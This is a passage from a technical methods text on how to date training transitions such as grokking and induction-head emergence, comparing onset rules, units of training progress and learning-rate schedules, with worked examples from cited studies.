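Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients for each weight matrix. Before each update, it adjusts this sum so that it has roughly the same strength in every direction. If the sum has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces it with an approximation of UVᵀ. It normally computes this approximation with five Newton–Schulz iterations. The variant proposed in the study reduces computation by using only one iteration, and it also drops a scaling factor from the update.

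The study fixed its main rule in advance, the first crossing of 95% held-out accuracy. It also reported the sustained crossing, after which accuracy stayed at or above 95% for the rest of the run. These are the means over eight seeds, in steps:

| Optimizer | First crossing | Sustained crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, one iteration, no scaling | 1,395 | 3,800 |
| Muon, five iterations, no scaling | 1,630 | 1,630 |
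| Standard Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 |

The one-iteration variant reaches onset 355 steps earlier than standard Muon when onset is defined as the first crossing, a difference that is statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.005). But on six of the eight seeds, accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23–38%. The variant is 2,050 steps slower than standard Muon when onset is defined as the sustained crossing, though the study reports no significance test for this difference. The variant's mean sustained onset of 3,800 steps also combines runs that collapsed with runs that did not. If the two seeds that did not collapse had onsets near 1,395, the other six averaged about 4,600.

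The reversal also appeared in a separate comparison over five seeds in which both versions kept the scaling factor, so the missing factor does not explain it. With one iteration, the network first reached 95% at step 1,544 on average but held it only from step 3,136. With five iterations, it reached 95% at step 1,856 and held it from then on.

The learning rate does matter. The study repeated the comparison at three learning rates with four seeds each. The table shows the variant's mean onset minus that of standard Muon, so a negative number means that the variant was faster:

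| Learning rate | First crossing | Sustained crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −606 | −606 |
| 0.001 | −344 | +694 |
| 0.003 | −219 | +969 |

At the lowest rate, accuracy did not collapse under either optimizer, so the two rules agree, though the 606-step difference is not statistically significant. At the two higher rates, the sign of the difference flips.

The sustained times in this table warrant some caution. At a learning rate of 0.001, standard Muon's mean sustained crossing was 4,744 steps, compared with 1,750 in the eight-seed experiment at the same rate. The study does not explain the discrepancy. Longer runs could have caused it by leaving more time for a late dip.

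The first crossing shows when a network first reaches a general solution, so it suits a test of whether an optimizer finds that solution sooner. It is also useful to someone who saves checkpoints and can stop training once accuracy is high enough. The sustained crossing shows when the network keeps the solution, so it is better for someone who plans to continue training or study later checkpoints. The one-iteration variant finds the solution sooner but, at the two higher learning rates, takes longer to settle on it, so "groks faster" is too vague to describe it.

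### Rules based on the shape of the curve

An accuracy of 95% is easy to interpret, but many internal measures have no obvious threshold. For those measures, researchers can date a transition by the shape of the curve.

**Steepest slope.** This rule finds the interval between neighbouring checkpoints with the fastest rise:

T = the tᵢ that maximizes (m(tᵢ₊₁) − m(tᵢ)) / (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

One rule sets the onset at the time when the measure improves fastest. This assumes that the curve has one main rise. Aoyama and colleagues note that an earlier study of how language models acquire syntax used this rule.

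This rule is sensitive to noise because subtracting two noisy values combines their errors. Suppose a logistic curve with w = 200 is evaluated every 10 steps, with a random error of 1 percentage point each time. The curve never rises by more than about 1.25 points between evaluations, while the error in each difference is about 1.4 points. With evaluations every 100 steps, the largest rise is about 12 points, well above the error. Frequent evaluation therefore makes smoothing necessary. Averaging over equal numbers of earlier and later checkpoints does not move the steepest point of a symmetric rise. If accuracy collapses and then recovers faster than it first rose, the rule gives the time of the recovery.

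**First knot.** Researchers can also fit three connected straight lines to the curve:

m(t) ≈ β₀ + β₁t + β₂ · max(0, t − k₁) + β₃ · max(0, t − k₂)

The fit minimizes the squared error over the slopes and the two knots, k₁ and k₂, and the onset is k₁. Aoyama and colleagues used this rule because their prefix-matching curves had a flat stretch, an abrupt rise and a plateau. The first knot marks the start of the rise, so it is useful for studying what happened just before a transition.

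A single bad evaluation has little influence on the fit, but the exact position of a gentle bend is hard to determine. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be noisy, but when they trained two more seeds for six of their configurations, the onset times varied little. Smoothing spreads out the rise, which moves the first knot earlier. Three lines cannot describe a curve that rises, collapses and recovers, so fitting them to one may put the knots in misleading places. A change in slope can move the knot and a high-threshold crossing in opposite directions.

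**Midpoint of a fitted S-curve.** Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit accuracy with

m(t) = a · erf(s(t − t*)) + b

where erf, the error function, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The onset is t*, and s measures how sharp the rise is. At t* the fitted curve is halfway up and at its steepest, with a slope of 2as/√π. For accuracy that rises from 0 to 100%, Miller and colleagues set a and b to 1/2. For a yes-or-no task in which guessing already gives 50%, they set a to 1/4 and b to 3/4. In general, a is half the range of accuracy and b is the middle of the range. (The general formulas printed in the paper do not match these values, but the values are right.)

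According to Miller and colleagues, fitting an S-shaped curve averages out noise, and a poor fit is a sign that the measured curve is not S-shaped. Symmetric smoothing lowers s but leaves t* almost unchanged. If the measured curve falls back after rising, no choice of t* and s can describe it, and t* may land between the first rise and the recovery, so researchers should discard the fitted onset.

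If researchers also fit the height of the curve, the halfway point can fall at different values in different runs. A network that levels off at 60% accuracy is assigned an onset when it reaches 30%, even though it never comes near a 95% threshold.

Rules based on shape can also return an onset for a run that has no transition, because even noise has a steepest slope. Aoyama and colleagues therefore gave no onset time to models whose prefix-matching score stayed within the limit for random attention, which was 0.16 for a context of 16 tokens.

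### Change-point detection

Change-point methods estimate where the typical value of a curve changes. They do not need a threshold on the measure or an assumed shape for the rise, so they suit measures that researchers do not yet understand well. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two of these methods to a language model trained on 100 million words. At each checkpoint, they compared how unlikely grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence were under the model. For each of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, they dated when the values for the two versions separated.

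Their first method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), splits the n checkpoints into an earlier and a later group and picks the split where the two averages differ most:

T = the t that maximizes | mean(m after t) − mean(m up to t) |

The second method uses a software library called ruptures. It divides the curve into segments so as to minimize

Σ C(segment) + penalty

where C measures how much the values vary within a segment. The onset is the first boundary. A larger penalty produces fewer segments, so it decides how big a change must be to count.

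The two methods are closely related. If C is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean, and the curve has only two segments, ruptures maximizes the squared difference between the two segments' averages multiplied by t(n − t)/n. This factor gives less weight to splits near either end, where one of the averages comes from only a few noisy values. Manna and colleagues used a version of CUSUM without this factor. Many of its onsets fall at step 350, the second checkpoint, or after step 28,000 in a run of 30,800 steps. They ran ruptures with a different C, which also responds to changes in the spread of the values.

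The methods gave very different average onsets:

| Kind of contrast | Number | CUSUM | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct from early on | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Model correct only later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Model wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

With CUSUM, the contrasts that the model got right only later separated about 13,000 steps after those it got right early, but with ruptures the gap is 760 steps. The contrasts that the model got wrong separated about 1,800 steps before the early correct ones with CUSUM and about 560 steps after them with ruptures. The order of these last two groups therefore depends on the method, although the CUSUM difference between them is not statistically significant.

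Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method, partly because it distinguished the groups more clearly. Choosing a method for that reason is risky because it favours whichever method gives the largest effect. They compared kinds of sentence within one training run, but a researcher comparing a control run with an intervened run could choose a method for the same reason.

Change-point methods average over many checkpoints, so they are robust to noise in the middle of a run. They usually assume that errors at neighbouring checkpoints are independent, however, and smoothing the curve makes those errors correlated, which may cause the ruptures package to find extra boundaries. If the curve rises and later collapses, CUSUM may return the time of the collapse, while ruptures can detect both changes.

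The length of the run affects the onset even without noise. For a logistic curve with its midpoint at step 5,000 and w = 200, CUSUM gives an onset of 5,000 if the run lasts 10,000 steps. If the run continues to step 20,000 with the curve flat at its maximum, the onset moves to about 4,770, provided the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

### Checking whether the sign survives

Researchers who have saved their curves can recompute the onset times without retraining. To check a result, they can calculate the difference in onset time between the intervened and control runs over a range of thresholds, and again under a second rule. If the main rule is the first crossing, the sustained crossing is a good second rule because it responds to relapses.

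Here is an invented example, in steps:

| Threshold | Control, first crossing | Intervened, first crossing | Effect by first crossing | Effect by sustained crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 2,400 | −600 | −500 |
| 80% | 3,300 | 2,800 | −500 | −300 |
| 95% | 3,800 | 3,700 | −100 | +400 |
| 98% | 4,100 | 4,600 | +500 | +1,400 |
| 99% | 4,400 | 6,200 | +1,800 | +2,300 |

A study that used the first crossing of 95% accuracy would report that the intervention made the transition slightly earlier, while one that used 99% would report a long delay. Researchers currently use both thresholds. The full table supports the more precise claim that the intervened network starts to generalize sooner but takes longer to become highly accurate.

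Researchers should still choose one main rule before they see the results, as *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* did, so that they cannot pick the most favourable row afterwards. The thresholds should cover most of the rise and include those used in comparable studies. For a rule without a threshold, researchers can vary other settings, such as the smoothing window, the number of line segments or the penalty. If the effect has the same sign throughout, they can say that the transition came earlier or later and give the range of effects. If the sign changes, they should name the rule and threshold in the claim, for example "reached 95% accuracy sooner but held it later".

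## Sharp and gradual transitions: moved, stretched or weakened

In physics, a steep change counts as a phase transition only if it becomes steeper as the system approaches some limit, such as infinite size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that grokking experiments usually include no such limit, so it uses "phase transition" operationally. In training, sharpness is a matter of degree. For an intervention study, a transition is sharp enough if it takes much less time than the shift in onset that researchers want to measure. One onset time then describes the transition well, because every sensible rule for locating the onset gives nearly the same answer, while describing a gradual transition takes more than one number.

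### Two curves with the same midpoint

Two logistic curves can both rise from 0 to 1 and reach their midpoint at step 5,000 but differ in width. If the control curve has a width w of 200 and the intervened curve has a width of 600, the intervened run starts to improve earlier and finishes later.

| Onset rule | Control | Intervened | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing of 5% | 4,411 | 3,233 | −1,178 |
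| Tangent at the midpoint meets zero | 4,600 | 3,800 | −800 |
| Midpoint | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Crossing of 95% | 5,589 | 6,767 | +1,178 |
| Crossing of 99% | 5,919 | 7,757 | +1,838 |

The tangent rule extends the steepest part of the curve downwards as a straight line. A logistic curve has height 1/2 and slope 1/(4w) at its midpoint, so this line reaches zero 2w steps before the midpoint.

The intervention stretched the transition, but no single row of the table can show this. Depending on the rule, the transition appears to happen more than 1,000 steps earlier, more than 1,000 steps later or at the same point as before.

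The general formula explains the pattern. A logistic curve with midpoint τ completes a fraction p of its rise at

t_p = τ + w · ln(p / (1 − p))

so an intervention that changes both τ and w has the effect

Δt_p = Δτ + Δw · ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is −2.94 at 5%, zero at 50%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. A change in width therefore shifts the crossing step more at thresholds farther from 50%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares networks of different depths, architectures and activation functions, and dates generalization by the first step with at least 99% accuracy. If one of these choices added 100 steps to w, that step would come about 460 steps later even if the midpoint stayed the same.

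If the intervention also delays the midpoint by 1,000 steps, widths of 200 and 600 give effects ranging from −178 steps at the 5% threshold to +2,178 at the 95% threshold. Widths of 20 and 60 give effects from +882 to +1,118, so a researcher could report a delay of about 1,000 steps at any of these thresholds. For logistic curves, the effect has the same sign at every threshold from 5% to 95% if the midpoint moves by more than 2.94 times the change in width.

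If two rising curves of any shape never cross, the same run comes first at every threshold they both reach. If they cross once, the effect has opposite signs at thresholds above and below the crossing.

Stretching seems to be common in grokking. Miller and colleagues varied the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in two settings, a linear model that learned to imitate another linear model and a small network that learned the parity of a string of bits. In both, held-out accuracy rose less steeply when the relative delay was longer. An intervention that delays grokking may therefore also stretch it, in which case measuring the delay at a 99% threshold would give a larger value than measuring it at the midpoint.

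An intervention that slows all learning by the same factor both shifts and stretches the transition, because it multiplies τ and w by that factor and leaves the ratio w/τ unchanged. Researchers who find that both τ and w changed should check whether w/τ also changed before they look for two separate effects.

### A curve that levels off lower

An intervention can also change the measured onset by weakening the transition without changing its timing. For example, if the midpoint stays at step 5,000 and the width at 200, but the final level drops from 1.0 to 0.6, the intervened curve is the control curve multiplied by 0.6.

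The control curve crosses 0.5 at step 5,000. The intervened curve reaches 0.5 after five-sixths of its rise, at 5,000 + 200 · ln 5, or about step 5,320. A researcher who used this threshold would report a delay of about 320 steps.

For a threshold c and a final level A, the apparent delay is

w · ln((1 − c) / (A − c))

The delay is about 170 steps at a threshold of 0.3 and about 740 at 0.59. A very low threshold shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it, because it approaches w · ln(1/A), about 100 steps, as the threshold c approaches zero.

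The apparent delay is proportional to the width. With w = 20, the crossing of 0.5 would move by only 32 steps, but with w = 600 it would move by 966. This error is therefore also small for sharp transitions, as long as both runs end well above the threshold.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The plateau example uses absolute thresholds, which are the same for every run. A relative threshold is a fraction of each run's own final level. At 50%, the threshold is 0.5 for the control run and 0.3 for the intervened run. Both curves cross their thresholds at step 5,000, so the false delay disappears.

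Researchers who time brain signals often use relative thresholds, because the size of a response varies from person to person. In *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*, Liesefeld (2018) defines onset latency as the time at which a response reaches a set percentage of its own amplitude, such as 30%. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, applied a similar idea to training. They tracked the surprisal of 611 common words in four language models. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. They counted a word as learned when an S-curve fitted to its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of a random guess to the lowest level the model reached for that word.

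Chang and Bergen measured the fall from chance, which matters for choosing a threshold. If accuracy on a yes-or-no task rises from 50% to 90%, the midpoint of the rise is 70%, which is a usable threshold. Half of the final level is 45%, which the network exceeds before training starts.

Thresholds set relative to a run's final level are misleading when the run stops before its curve has levelled off. For example, a measure that rises in a straight line from zero reaches half of its final level halfway through the run, so training for twice as long doubles its onset time. Noise can also distort the final level. The highest of many noisy evaluations is usually too high, so averaging the last few is safer.

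A rise in two stages causes a less obvious problem. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that the learning curves of words tend to pause at an intermediate level, close to the surprisal of a model that predicts from word frequency alone. A single S-curve was unreliable for such data, so the study fitted a double S-curve.

A pause in learning can make a relative threshold show a delay that didn't happen, as in this invented example. The vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so a uniform random guess has a surprisal of 15 bits. In both runs, the surprisal of a word falls to 9 bits by step 1,000 and stays there until step 10,000. It then falls to 4 bits in the control run and 2 bits in the intervened run. A threshold halfway between the initial and final surprisal is therefore 9.5 bits for the control run and 8.5 bits for the intervened run. The control run crosses its threshold before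 step 1,000, when it has learned only the word's frequency, and the intervened run crosses after step 10,000. The relative threshold thus gives a delay of more than 9,000 steps, although the intervention only lowered the final surprisal and delayed nothing. An absolute threshold of 8 bits would give almost the same onset for both runs.

An absolute threshold is better when a particular level matters. Someone who needs a network that gets 95% of sums right does not care when it reached half of its final accuracy. A relative threshold is better for asking when a mechanism formed, if both runs have levelled off and their final levels differ for other reasons. Reporting both is useful because if the intervened run is late by the absolute threshold but on time by the relative one, the intervention probably weakened the transition.

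Some researchers keep an absolute threshold but move it closer to the start of the transition. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a synthetic task in which only one token in each sequence matters. They measured how long the loss stayed on its initial plateau of about 0.5, and in most experiments they counted the plateau as over when the loss fell to 0.1. When they made one token recur across training examples, the speed of learning after the plateau differed drastically between conditions, so they raised the threshold to 0.4.

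The loss falls from 0.5 towards zero, so reaching a threshold of 0.1 requires 80% of the improvement, while reaching 0.4 requires only 20%. Changing the threshold was sensible because the question was when the plateau ended, but Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that it made the results harder to compare with the other experiments.

### Batch size, context length and repetition

In their first experiment, Aoyama and colleagues tested separately for shifts and slope changes in language models. They trained two-layer transformers with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. In one series, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, with a context of 1,024 tokens. In another, they varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens, with 16 sequences per batch. In the third, they fixed the batch size and context length and varied the share of training passages that contain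 a repeated pair of tokens.

For each model, they fitted three lines to the highest prefix-matching score of any head, and took the onset in steps from the first knot and the slope from the second line. They then calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values:

| Varied | Settings in the test | Correlation with onset | Correlation with slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8 | −1.0 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.49) |
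| Context length | 7 | −1.0 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Repetition | 7 | −0.64 (p = 0.12) | 0.93 (p = 0.002) |

Larger batches brought the onset forward, more repetition made the rise steeper, and longer contexts did both. The same patterns appeared in logit attribution and in the mean rank of the correct token, but they were weaker in recall accuracy.

Aoyama and colleagues attribute the shifts in onset to the number of tokens in each update, and the changes in slope to how often repeated pairs occur in the model's input. Longer contexts increase both quantities, which would explain why they shift the onset and change the slope. But this explanation requires repetition to have no effect on onset, which a non-significant result from seven settings cannot establish.

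With seven settings, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% interval around −0.64 runs from −0.94 to +0.21, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency for repetition to make the onset earlier. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a shift, so the same −0.64 could come from onsets that differ by 1% or by 50%.

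These tests used one seed per setting. Aoyama and colleagues reran six configurations with more seeds, but not the repetition series. In those six, the standard deviation of the onset was roughly 2% to 16%. If onsets in the repetition series varied by a similar amount, the tests could easily have missed a real shift of 5% or 10%.

The test also leaves out the model trained on the least repetition, with a repeated pair in only 30% of passages, because it formed no induction heads. If its onset is ranked as the latest, the correlation strengthens to about −0.76 and the p-value falls to about 0.03. Whether a model that formed no induction heads within a billion tokens should count as having a very late onset is debatable, but the conclusion that repetition causes no shift depends partly on excluding it.

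The slope of the middle line is the height of the rise divided by its duration, so a steeper slope can reflect a higher rise as well as a quicker one. A score that climbs to 0.8 in 1,000 steps has twice the slope of one that climbs to 0.4 in the same time. In the repetition series, models with more repetition also ended with higher prefix-matching scores, so some of the correlation of 0.93 may reflect stronger induction heads rather than faster formation. In the batch-size series, where larger batches left weaker heads, an unchanged slope would mean that the rise took less time. Dividing each slope by the height of its rise would separate the two effects.

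Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition in the training data made recall emerge sooner. They trained four-layer transformers on a synthetic task in which a sequence lists pairs of tokens and the model has to give the partner of one of them. They defined emergence as the first time accuracy reached 5%. When the queried pair appeared several times in the training contexts, recall emerged up to about four times sooner, even though the test sequences had no repetition. Making some tokens more common as queries across the training data sped up emergence by a factor of about two.

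The two studies differ in task and data, so they do not contradict each other. They also use different onset rules, which might explain part of the gap between them. If repetition makes the rise steeper but leaves the first knot in place, the curve crosses any level above the knot sooner, so the transition would appear earlier under a threshold rule but not under a first-knot rule. However, a steeper rise alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold speed-up at a threshold as low as 5%.

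Too much repetition also lowered the recall models' final test accuracy, although their training accuracy still rose sooner. The models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner in the context, which fail on sequences without repetition.

### Averages that look gradual

Researchers often plot the average curve over several seeds, which can be gradual even if every run has a sharp transition. For example, if five runs have w = 50 and midpoints at steps 4,000, 4,500, 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000, each run goes from 10% to 90% in about 220 steps, but the average curve takes 2,000. An intervention that only made onset times more variable between seeds would therefore appear to stretch the transition.

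The average curve also starts to rise too early. It reaches 10% at about step 4,000, when the first run is halfway up, but the individual runs reach 10% at step 4,890 on average. The same problem occurs with electrical brain signals, where responses that start at different times produce an average that starts earlier than the typical response. The documentation for *ERPLAB*, a toolbox for analysing these signals, recommends the point at which the average reaches 50% of its peak as more representative. In the example with five runs, the midpoint of the average curve and the average midpoint of the individual runs are both at step 5,000.

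Averaging reduces noise, and the jackknife method Liesefeld describes keeps this benefit while still estimating uncertainty. It leaves out one participant at a time, averages the others and measures the onset of each average. Because these averages share most of their data, they differ much less than the participants do, and the statistical test has to correct for this. The same procedure could work with seeds in place of participants. It suits the midpoint better than the width, because averaging inflates the width.

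### What to report for a gradual transition

A useful description of a transition gives its location, width and final level in each condition, with an uncertainty for each number. Researchers can get these by fitting an S-curve to every run. Without a fit, they can use the step at which a run completes half of its rise, the time from 10% to 90% of the rise, and the average of the last few evaluations. In the example with equal midpoints, both runs have the same location and final level, but the time from 10% to 90% grows from about 880 to about 2,640 steps.

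The uncertainties should come from the spread between seeds. A curve-fitting program also gives standard errors, but these describe only how well the curve fits one run.

A fit can separate the midpoint τ, the width w and the final level A only if the run continues until the curve levels off. Early in the rise, a logistic curve is close to A · exp((t − τ)/w), so lowering the final level has almost the same effect as moving the midpoint later. With w = 200, curves with A = 1 and τ = 5,000 and with A = 0.6 and τ = 4,898 differ by less than half a percentage point up to step 4,500. A researcher who stopped there could not tell whether the intervention had moved the transition or weakened it.

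Curves that pause, collapse or keep climbing do not fit this description, so it is better to compare them whole. Researchers can subtract the control curve from the intervened curve at every checkpoint and plot the difference with a confidence band across seeds. In the example with equal midpoints, the plot shows the intervened run 23 percentage points ahead at step 4,500 and 23 points behind at step 5,500.

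The area between the curves summarizes this plot in one number. If both curves rise steadily from 0 to 1, the signed area equals the onset difference averaged over all thresholds. In the same example, the signed area is zero because the lead and the lag cancel. The absolute area, which counts both as positive, is about 555 steps.

If the final levels differ, the area keeps growing as training continues. In the plateau example, the area is 2,000 steps at the end of a 10,000-step run and 6,000 at the end of a 20,000-step run, although the intervention did not change the timing. Researchers who report an area should therefore choose the end point in advance and also report the final levels.

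## Comparing runs at equal steps, tokens, compute or distance from the transition

When researchers subtract one onset time from another, they assume that step 5,000 marks the same point in training in both runs. It may not, because each step in one run can use twice as much data or more computation. The intervention may also have started halfway through training. Researchers therefore need to choose both the unit in which they count training and the point from which they start counting.

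### The same onset in steps and in tokens

Batch size shows how much the unit matters. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to the onset of induction heads in 35 language models, including six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If K is the fitted constant, about 574,000, the formula is

updates to emergence = K / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where an update is one optimizer step, and B and C are again the batch size in sequences and the context length in tokens. Each update uses B · C tokens, so multiplying by B · C gives

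tokens to emergence = K · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Under the formula, doubling the batch size multiplies the steps to emergence by 2^−0.37 ≈ 0.77, a 23% decrease, and the tokens by 2^0.63 ≈ 1.55, a 55% increase. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives emergence at about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) for 16 sequences per batch and about 2,170 updates (71 million tokens) for 32.

Counting updates and counting tokens give different results because the exponent, 0.37, lies between 0 and 1. If emergence depended only on the number of updates, the exponent would be 0, and doubling the batch size would double the tokens and leave the updates unchanged. The exponent would be 1 if emergence depended only on the number of tokens, and doubling the batch size would then halve the updates. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the batch size makes each update more effective, but less than twice as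 effective.

The reversal doesn't depend on the formula. Aoyama and colleagues trained some configurations with three seeds, and these are the average onsets (geometric means) for a context of 1,024 tokens:

| Sequences per batch | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 3,200 | 53 million |
| 128 | about 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | about 810 | 426 million |

The size of the effect is less certain than its sign. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences cut the number of updates before emergence by about 16%, whereas the formula predicts 40%. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to the six configurations with three seeds, the batch exponent was 0.47. When they dated emergence by recall accuracy in the full set of models, the exponent was 0.59. Doubling the batch size makes emergence 28% earlier in updates and 44% later in tokens with the first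 exponent, and 34% earlier in updates and 33% later in tokens with the second.

Context length has a similar effect. By the formula, doubling it means 35% fewer updates and 30% more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this pattern does not hold for very long contexts, where the right earlier token is harder to find, but they have not established this.

Aoyama and colleagues define an axis called "token-weighted updates" as the number of updates multiplied by B^0.37 · C^0.62, where B is batch size and C is context length. On this axis, the formula puts emergence at the same value, K, for every batch size and context length. The axis therefore cannot show whether batch size matters, but it could help a researcher whose runs differ in batch size for practical reasons check whether something else, such as the data, moved the transition.

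### Which unit suits which claim

If two runs use the same number of tokens and the same amount of computation per step, all the units are proportional and the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, the right unit depends on the question:

| Unit | Question |
|---|---|
| Updates | How many times must the optimizer adjust the weights? |
| Tokens | How much text does the network need? |
| Compute | How many arithmetic operations does training take? |
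| Wall-clock time | How long does training take on this hardware, with this code? |

"Tokens" needs a definition if the loss ignores some of them. The HAPAX scheme, for example, drops 31.7% of tokens from the loss. Suppose an ability appears at step 1,000 in the control run and at step 1,400 under HAPAX. It appears 40% later if we count all the tokens the model has read, but about 4% earlier if we count only those that contributed to the loss, because 1,400 × 0.683 is about 956.

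Compute matters when the runs differ in model size. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on the number of updates before induction heads emerge, but compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.9 billion parameters therefore needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the transition as one with 70 million. Their estimate leaves room for some effect on updates, since its 95% interval across a hundredfold range of sizes runs from an onset 45% earlier to one 78% later.

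Compute or wall-clock time is the fair unit when an intervention changes the cost of a step and the claim is that it saves resources. If c is the cost per step, the relative cost of reaching the transition is

(T₁ · c₁) / (T₀ · c₀)

so a method that needs 20% fewer steps saves nothing if each step costs 25% more. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* reports all three quantities for the same runs, averaged over eight seeds, up to the first crossing of 95% accuracy:

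| Optimizer | Steps | Compute (trillion operations) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Standard Muon | 1,750 | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| Muon, one iteration, no scaling | 1,395 | 21.4 | 24.3 |

The order is the same in every column, but standard Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks from 27% in steps to 23% in compute and 17% in seconds. These networks are tiny, and the results could differ for larger ones.

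Wall-clock time also depends on how efficient the code is. *ZEMA* (2026), which introduces another optimizer, reports that each step of its optimizer takes 1.59 times as long as an AdamW step in a direct implementation and 1.046 times as long in an efficient one. If an optimizer with these step times needed 27% fewer steps than AdamW, it would take 16% more time overall with the direct implementation and 24% less with the efficient one. Researchers who report seconds should therefore also report steps or compute.

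Wall-clock time is irrelevant to a claim about mechanism, such as whether repetition in the data makes induction heads form sooner. Updates or tokens are better measures, and it is worth giving both if the batch size or context length differs between runs.

### Learning-rate schedules

Two runs can use the same data and compute per step and still not be comparable at equal steps, because the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, usually varies during training. Many researchers raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it along a cosine curve:

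η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/H))

Here η(t) is the learning rate at step t and H is the planned length of the run, so the rate at any step depends on when the researcher intends to stop.

This can confound the measurement of a delay. Suppose a researcher plans 10,000 steps for the control run but 20,000 for the intervened run, expecting its transition to come late. If the learning rate follows a cosine decay to zero in both, then at step 6,000 it is at 35% of its peak in the control run and 79% in the intervened run. The difference in onset then reflects the schedule as well as the intervention. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise warns that extending a cosine run changes which schedule would have suited it from the beginning.

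The learning-rate schedule alone can change results at equal steps. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) compares language models trained with a constant learning rate and with a cosine schedule, starting from identical weights and using the same data order. The cosine models had lower held-out loss in all sixteen pairs of checkpoints. The pairs come from repeated conditions, so they are much weaker evidence than sixteen separate experiments. They also compare loss, not onset.

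The batch-size results of Aoyama and colleagues have this complication too. They trained every model on a billion tokens with a cosine schedule, so a run with 16 sequences per batch had about 61,000 updates and one with 512 had about 1,900. Induction heads emerged about 5% of the way through the first run and 43% of the way through the second. If the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, it was still close to its peak when the heads emerged in the small-batch run, but had dropped to about 62% of its peak when they emerged in the large-batch run. This might be one reason why the largest batches brought emergence forward so little. Comparing checkpoints at equal tokens, rather than equal updates, keeps them at the same point of the schedule.

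The simplest solution is to give both runs the same learning-rate schedule. As *ZEMA* points out, a comparison partway through training is then fair, even though stopping there would not give the same model as a shorter run with its own complete schedule. A constant learning rate also makes early and late checkpoints comparable. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) uses a constant rate after warm-up for this reason. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) kept the rate constant in its main run and lowered it only in separate branches when a finished model was needed.

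Lowering the learning rate later in training could change which run is ahead. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) varied warm-up length in a model with 100 million parameters and found that lowering the rate mostly preserved the ranking by loss. The exceptions came at higher peak rates and in branches started partway through training, where lowering the rate favoured longer warm-ups. The test used one seed, and onset times may not behave like the loss.

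If the schedules have to differ, researchers can plot progress against the sum of the learning rates used so far. This is only a rough correction, since in Howe's experiments halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the precursor and copying.

### Counting from initialization or from the intervention

Most studies count from initialization, which makes sense if the intervention lasts for the whole run. If it starts later, the earlier steps are the same in both runs, and counting them can only dilute the effect.

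*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies short pulses of weight decay at different points between fitting the training data and generalizing, and records how far each pulse moves generalization. The shifts were ordered by pulse strength for later pulses but had no stable order for early ones. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend on when it starts, which a single comparison of whole runs would not show.

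The starting point doesn't affect a difference in onset, but it does affect a ratio. If s is the step at which the intervention starts, then

(T₁ − s) − (T₀ − s) = T₁ − T₀

but (T₁ − s)/(T₀ − s) is not equal to T₁/T₀. In an invented example, the control network generalizes at step 10,000. A pulse at step 2,000 brings this forward to step 9,000, and a pulse at step 8,000 brings it forward to step 9,500. The early pulse saves more steps, 1,000 compared with 500. But it shortens the remaining wait by only 12.5%, from 8,000 steps to 7,000, while the late pulse shortens it by 25%, from 2,000 steps to 1,500.

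The control run needs the same starting point as the intervened run, so researchers should ideally copy one checkpoint and continue training it with and without the intervention. Suppose they instead apply a pulse at step 8,000 to every run that has not yet generalized, and compare these runs with all the control runs. Only the control group then includes fast runs that generalized before step 8,000, so even a pulse with no effect would appear to delay generalization.

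Some grokking studies measure the delay before generalization from the step at which the network fits its training data, but an intervention can move that step too. If the control network fits the data at step 500 and generalizes at step 5,000, and the intervened network fits it at step 1,500 and generalizes at step 5,500, the delay shrinks from 4,500 steps to 4,000. The intervened network still generalized 500 steps later than the control, and its delay is shorter only because it fit the training data 1,000 steps later.

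### Counting from each run's own transition

Researchers can also align runs at their transitions. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses the coordinate

t = (epoch − g) / g

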